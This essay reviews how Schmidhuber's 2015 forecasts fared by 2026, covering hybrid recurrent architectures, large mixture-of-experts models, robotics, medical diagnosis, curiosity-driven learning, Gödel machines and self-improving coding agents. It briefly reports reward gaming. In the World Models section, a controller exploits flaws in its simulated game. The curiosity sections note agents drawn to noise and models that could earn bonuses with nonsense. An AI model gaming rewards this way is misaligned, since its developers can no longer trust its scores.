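A matrix holds much more than a list. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models that *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares, each recurrent layer stores 262,144 numbers, 128 times as many as the list that represents a single word. But even a large fixed memory loses details, so developers now usually mix recurrent layers with a few full-attention layers. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), released hybrid models include Nvidia's Nemotron-H, IBM's Granite-4.0-H, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear. The largest Qwen3.5 model in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) has 397 billion parameters and 60 layers, 45 of them Gated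 DeltaNet and 15 full attention. Only the full-attention layers need more memory as the text grows, a difference that *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes in detail.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July 2026. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that three of every four attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet with a fixed-size memory. *KIMI LINEAR*, an earlier paper by Moonshot's researchers, claimed that a hybrid of this type outperformed full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. The researchers were testing their own design, but Moonshot then built its flagship model on it, which suggests the company trusted the result. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the weights of an updated model, K3.1 Pro, followed in November. K3.1 Pro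 led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index in early December.

Schmidhuber was therefore right that recurrence had a future, but that doesn't mean the LSTM won. Most of these recurrent layers replace attention inside a transformer and leave its other parts unchanged. They also lack the loop that makes an LSTM hard to train in parallel. An LSTM computes its gates from its own previous state, while Mamba, another popular recurrent design, computes them only from the input. Irie and Gershman call Mamba a "cell-only LSTM" and note that dropping the loop reduces the range of computations a network can perform. To speed up training, developers thus gave up some of the generality that had led Schmidhuber to call recurrent networks the ultimate ones.

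Researchers are still trying to improve the recurrent part. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) introduces KronLSTM, a design it tests both alone and alongside attention limited to the latest 2,048 tokens, which keeps total memory constant. According to the paper, linear attention becomes faster than ordinary attention at about 8,000 tokens, so developers have little reason to switch below that length. The leading American laboratories don't publish the full designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell how far they have switched.

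In a looser sense, even a pure transformer is recurrent. When it writes, it adds each new word to its input before choosing the next, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Models that reason in writing depend on this kind of loop, which a single pass through the layers lacks. The value of these repeated steps lends some support to Schmidhuber's argument about general computers. But if rereading one's own output counts as recurrence, almost any program that writes one word at a time is a recurrent network, and his forecast could hardly have failed. He meant an internal state that the network learns to carry forward, and transformers became dominant by training without one.

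### A trillion connections at the same price

Schmidhuber's forecast that the largest LSTM networks would "soon" have a trillion connections was right about size. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion connections in January 2021, less than six years after the AMA. By 2026, models this large were common enough that companies gave their weights away. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion connections, and Moonshot describes Kimi K3 on its own site as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion (Kimi, 2026).

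Schmidhuber was mostly wrong about design. The LSTM that came closest to a trillion connections was probably the one in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), in which Shazeer and colleagues placed up to 137 billion connections between LSTM layers. Shazeer co-wrote the transformer paper a few months later, and the Switch Transformer paper after that. Kimi K3 comes nearest to a trillion-connection recurrent network, but a quarter of its attention layers are not recurrent, and the rest are recurrent but not LSTMs.

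The price is harder to judge. By Schmidhuber's five-year rule, a thousandfold increase at constant cost would take until 2030, which is hard to call "soon". Memory per dollar has grown even more slowly. In 2015 a single $999 graphics card with 12 gigabytes could hold a billion connections at 32 bits each. A trillion connections take 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, which requires 16 RTX 5090 cards costing about $32,000 at their launch price.

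Schmidhuber's forecast looks more accurate when judged by the amount of arithmetic, because the largest networks no longer use all their connections at once. They divide many of them among "experts" and send each word to only a few. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model uses about 17 billion parameters for each word, or 4 per cent. At that ratio, a trillion-connection network does about 43 times as much arithmetic per word as a billion-connection LSTM, and the price of computing has fallen by a larger factor since 2015. Running such a network may therefore cost no more per word than Schmidhuber expected, as long as enough users share the memory. Training one costs far more than training the LSTMs of 2015, because developers also use much more text.

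### Robots

Schmidhuber was less sure that recurrent networks trained by rewards would find serious uses in robots within five years, but he had good reason to want recurrence there, since a robot needs some memory of what it has already seen. He told InfoQ that a Go player can see everything needed to choose the next move, but in football, as in most real situations, much is out of sight.

OpenAI produced the best early example. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) described a robot hand that turned a block to requested positions, controlled by an LSTM trained by trial and error in simulation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), a similar network controlled the hand while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The hand succeeded in about 60 per cent of attempts with moderate scrambles and 20 per cent with the hardest. Both results fell within the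 five years and used the method Schmidhuber had named, but the hand usually dropped the cube on difficult scrambles, so it was a research demonstration and hardly a serious application.

Robots have since moved closer to real work with a different kind of network. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success, though this was still a proof of concept eleven years after the forecast. The robot's software belongs to the Gemini family, which began as transformers trained on text and images and was later adapted to control machines. Schmidhuber had expected robots to advance through recurrent networks that learn from rewards, but much of the recent progress has come from general models already trained on broad data about the world.

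### Medical diagnosis

Schmidhuber repeated to InfoQ his forecast that minor extensions of existing algorithms would achieve superhuman feats, and gave medical diagnosis as an example. He argued that partial automation could save billions of dollars and bring expert diagnosis to people who can't afford it. His team had won a medical imaging contest in 2012.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports a much broader test. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests as they went. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, and physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. Specialists would probably have done better on the hard cases in their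 own fields, and physicians can't examine a simulated patient by hand. The results on the more typical cases are therefore more informative, because those cases are closer to a generalist's ordinary work.

Whether this took only a "minor extension" of the methods of 2015 depends mainly on how one counts the transformer. Its ingredients were familiar, as translation systems already used attention and researchers had long trained networks by passing errors backwards and by predicting the next item in a sequence. The most important change was removing recurrence, which let developers train on far more text than an LSTM could have handled in the same time. Modern language models also go through further stages of training that had no close counterpart in 2015. Schmidhuber was right that superhuman results would come without a new theory of intelligence, but he underrated how much a change of design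 could matter, at least when it replaced the LSTM, which he had co-invented.

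## Do AI systems now explore and improve themselves?

Schmidhuber also expected machines to choose their own experiments and improve how they learn. When a user asked in the AMA how AI could learn without a teacher, he described a theory of curiosity he had been developing since 1990. Curiosity has contributed little to the language models of 2026, which learn mostly from human writing and from problems with checkable answers. Self-improvement has progressed further. Some programs now rewrite parts of their own code, and AI agents do some of the work of AI researchers, but people still decide how the underlying models learn.

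### Reward for learning

A curious agent in Schmidhuber's theory has a controller, which chooses actions, and a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe after them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, the reward comes from outside, such as points for reaching a goal. Schmidhuber adds an internal reward for learning progress, which he described in FastML's selection as the controller's "fun".

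He measures this progress by compression. A model that predicts most of a recording makes it cheap to store, because only the model's mistakes need storing separately. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a cycle:

1. The controller acts, and the agent adds what it observes to a complete record of its past.
2. A learning algorithm adjusts the world model so that it compresses this record better.
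3. The agent counts how many bits the old and new models need for the same record, and the controller receives the difference as a reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the controller favour actions that it expects to bring more such rewards.

In symbols, the reward is

*r* = *C*(*p*ₒₗ𝒹, *h*) − *C*(*p*ₙₑ𝓌, *h*)

where *h* is the record and *C*(*p*, *h*) is the number of bits needed to store it using model *p*. The count should include the bits that describe the model itself, or else an agent could earn rewards by memorising random data.

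Suppose an agent can watch three screens. One is always dark, one shows random black and white dots, and one shows stripes. The table gives invented figures for how many bits are needed to store the same 1,000 dots from each screen as the world model trains.

| Screen | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, already familiar | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
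| Random dots | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Stripes | 1,000 | 400 | 50 | 50 | 600, 350, 0 |

The model keeps getting about half of the random dots wrong, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors would watch them forever. An agent rewarded for progress would prefer the stripes, but only until it had learned them. Schmidhuber's first curious agent, in 1990, was rewarded for errors and had the same weakness, because he assumed that a model with large errors would go on to improve. In 1991 he switched to rewarding improvement and added a network that learned to predict how much the world model would change.

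Measuring learning progress takes a lot of computation because the agent has to test two models on a growing record, and the reward may come long after the action that earned it. Learning progress also doesn't measure usefulness. An agent could keep earning rewards from an endless supply of new stripe patterns that are easy to learn but have no use. Schmidhuber assumes that explaining the past better can only help with future tasks, and he cites experiments by his own group in which curiosity helped agents collect outside rewards faster. His assumption is most plausible where outside rewards are rare, which is the case he had in mind.

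### Learning to query a world model

In the AMA, Schmidhuber said he was working on a general problem solver based on recurrent networks. Nearly nine months later, he published the design in *On Learning to Think* (Schmidhuber, 2015). He had taken the design from an autumn 2014 grant proposal.

His earlier agents could plan by running the world model forward one time step at a time and comparing the imagined futures. He wanted an agent that could skip irrelevant details, as people do when they plan a journey without imagining every footstep. So *On Learning to Think* adds connections from the controller to the world model and back. The controller can use them to send the model a pattern of numbers as a query and read the resulting activity as an answer. It learns which queries are useful, or learns to ignore the model if it doesn't help.

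The controller and the world model train in turn. The world model's weights stay frozen while the controller learns. Then, in a "sleep phase", the world model trains on the recorded experience, including failed attempts. In Schmidhuber's example, a world model has learned from videos of people putting toys in boxes, and a robot's controller has to do the same job with a different kind of arm. If the model already represents typical movements of hands and elbows, the controller only has to find and adapt that knowledge, which may take far less searching than learning the task from scratch.

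The argument holds only if the two tasks share enough structure and the controller can find that structure inside a huge network. The report presented a design and a reason to expect it to work, and Schmidhuber left the experiments to separate papers.

Schmidhuber and David Ha tested a simpler version in *World Models* (2018). One network compressed each video frame, an LSTM predicted the next compressed frame, and a controller with fewer than a thousand weights used both to steer a simulated racing car. In a second game, the controller trained entirely inside the world model's imitation of the game. At first it exploited errors in the imitation by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing, but it later played the real game successfully. This showed that a small controller could make good use of a large model. But the controller couldn't send queries to the model, and the model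 learned from recordings of random play, so the experiment didn't test curiosity.

### Curiosity in games and language models

Other researchers tested curiosity in video games. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) summarises two early methods. VIME (2016) rewarded an agent for becoming less uncertain about how its environment worked, which is close to learning progress. Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2017) rewarded prediction error, as Schmidhuber had in 1990, and their agent got through about 30 per cent of a Super Mario level without any points from the game. In 2018, OpenAI researchers used another form of prediction error to beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are very rare. But when researchers put a television in a virtual maze and let a curiosity-driven agent change channels, it learned to reach the goal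 much more slowly, a practical case of Schmidhuber's random-screen problem.

Most of the recent work on language models also rewards surprise or uncertainty instead of progress. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trains a small network to predict the language model's next internal state and uses the network's error as a bonus. The bonus is zero when the model picks one of its most likely words. *CDE* (2025) rewards answers to which the model assigns a low probability, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, since a model could otherwise earn it by writing improbable nonsense. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) gives a bonus for exploration only when an answer is wrong, which concentrates exploration on hard problems.

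Curiosity can also help an agent find information it needs. The dialogue paper rewards a model for learning about the person it is talking to, for example by asking good questions. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes an agent that operates a phone and looks up information when it is uncertain about an unfamiliar app. *MAGELLAN* (2025) is closer to Schmidhuber's theory because its agents predict their own learning progress and use the predictions to choose goals.

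Language models might also reduce the computation needed to measure learning progress. They can learn from examples in their input without any change to their weights, so a researcher could compare a model's predictions with and without a new observation instead of retraining it. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) proves that this method can't, in general, avoid bias when actions affect what happens later. In simpler settings where time plays no part, such as choosing which examples to label, the measured reward approaches the true learning progress.

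These methods start from models already trained on enormous amounts of human text, and several keep a checkable answer as the main reward. Curiosity has therefore probably contributed little to recent advances, though nobody has measured its contribution directly. The first half of Schmidhuber's theory, about compression, has done much better than the second, about curiosity. Language models learn by predicting text, which is equivalent to compressing it, and this has been enormously productive. But developers, rather than the models, choose the text and then set the mathematics and programming problems, which a computer can mark.

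That last stage of training nevertheless includes something like boredom. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, a model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, just as Schmidhuber's curious agent earns no reward from the dark screen or the random dots. But the method only filters the problems the model is given, whereas Schmidhuber's agent would invent its own.

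### A proof before every change

The "real big thing" of the AMA was progress in the learning method itself. Ordinary training changes a network's weights by a rule that people wrote. A second program could improve that rule, but it would need a fixed rule of its own. In his 1987 thesis, Schmidhuber stacked such levels, using evolution to find better methods of evolving programs. Self-referential learning removes the need for a fixed top level by putting the learning method inside the code that the system can change. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) reserves "true RSI" for self-referential systems that also have some way to keep only useful changes.

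The Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, uses mathematical proof for this purpose. According to Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, it starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know of its environment, and its utility function, which measures how well it is doing. The machine may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that

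*u*(switch now) > *u*(keep searching)

where *u* is expected future utility. The right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite that the machine might find later. So a rewrite that passes the test is the best choice overall, given the machine's resources and provided its axioms are consistent, and the machine can't get stuck with a merely local improvement.

Some useful proofs are easy. For example, if the machine can double the speed of a subroutine it will use for years, it can prove that a short interruption is worthwhile without calculating its exact future utility. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass up some good rewrites. It must also pass up those whose proofs it can't find in the time it has.

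The search time is a more practical obstacle. The machine tries programs that generate proofs, and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. If the right program is 50 instructions long, and each instruction is one of ten possible ones, it gets about one part in 10⁵⁰ of the time. A computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need more than 10³¹ seconds to give that program one step, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The machine could speed up its own search, but it would first have to find a proof that the change was useful.

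Another difficulty is that nobody can write axioms that capture how real AI systems will behave. A new search tool may improve one language model's results and worsen another's, depending on their training. Engineers routinely adopt unproven changes. The transformer, for example, replaced the LSTM in translation because it scored better in tests, without any proof beforehand that it would. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, humans can't do much either.

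### Tests instead of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) drop the proof and test each change instead. Schmidhuber took this approach in the 1990s with self-modifying programs that had to keep increasing their reward per unit of time. The new version can use a language model's knowledge of programming to suggest changes.

The system begins with one coding agent, made up of a language model, two tools and the Python code that connects them. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

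After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on a subset of SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were mostly sensible engineering. The agents learned to view parts of a file instead of the whole, to replace individual pieces of text, and to try a task several times and pick the best attempt.

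The system chose its best agent using the same SWE-bench tasks, so that score may be somewhat inflated. The transfer tests are better evidence. When Zhang and colleagues moved the SWE-bench agent to Polyglot, it scored 28.9 per cent, almost as well as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent transferred less well, scoring only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent.

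Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains tapered off early, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. The recursion was modest, however, because the language model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive never changed. The agents could in principle have rewritten the code that trains a language model, but the team left that for later because of the cost. Even without that training, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

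The archive matters because the best agent can descend from agents that scored lower than their own parents, as two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 design from Schmidhuber's group in Saudi Arabia, builds on this observation. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the machine guides its search by the performance of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. A mediocre agent with excellent descendants can therefore be a better parent than a higher-scoring agent. This comes closer to the Gödel machine's criterion, the long-term value of a change, but the system has to estimate that value from a limited number of tests.

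### AI that does AI research

AI companies are pursuing self-improvement mainly by giving research tasks to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that the company's agents had completed, without help, 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Longer tasks needed more supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that people had helped with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

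A 46 per cent success rate doesn't measure how much faster research gets, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and still have to check the results and wait for experiments to finish. Even if such tasks filled a researcher's whole day and agents did 46 per cent of the work instantly, the researcher would get less than twice as much done. The doubling since March is more impressive than the figure itself, because if growth continued at anything like that rate, people would soon be left with only the hardest parts.

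Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI contributes to its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) described a company report that found no significant speed-up in that progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and an internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. In an interview reported by The News International in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

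Both statements could be true, because help from AI may be what keeps progress steady if each further advance is harder to find. But the October report is the better guide to whether an acceleration had begun, at least up to October, because it includes figures and the interview has no estimate of how much slower progress would have been without AI.

Research agents also differ from the self-improving systems that Schmidhuber had in mind.

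| System | What it can change | What decides whether a change stays |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any of its own code, including how it searches for changes | A proof |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a fixed language model | Scores on coding tests |
| AI research agents | Code and experiments for other models, including their successors | Researchers' tests and judgement |

An agent that fixes a training run saves a researcher time but doesn't change the learning method. If an agent discovers a better training method, however, its company can use it to train the next model, which may then discover another. This loop improves how AI learns, but it involves a whole company, and people choose the goals and approve the changes. It falls short of Schmidhuber's definition, which requires the system to modify its own learning algorithm. The distinction may not matter much for the speed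 of progress, because a company can repeat the loop whether or not any single program rewrites itself.

### Self-improving hardware

In September 2026, Schmidhuber thought self-improvement in software had become practical, largely because computing was about 100 million times cheaper than in 1987. He added that full self-improvement would also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world.

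Schmidhuber has an interest in both claims because he advises Sakana AI, which employs three of the Darwin Gödel Machine's five authors and wants to build AI for robots and factories. Sakana AI says his 1987 thesis directly shaped that system. Zhang and colleagues do cite the thesis and take the Gödel machine as their starting point, so they drew on his ideas, but the system's practical success also depended on language models that learned to program from human code.

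Schmidhuber made the point about hardware before he joined Sakana AI. In his work on the Gödel machine, he imagined a machine with a hundred-year lifetime that uses the first ten years to build itself a faster computer. A program can rewrite itself to use its processor more efficiently, but it can't make the processor faster that way, so software improvement must eventually reach a limit. That limit may be a long way off. At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, better software could make AI far more capable long before robots can build its chips.
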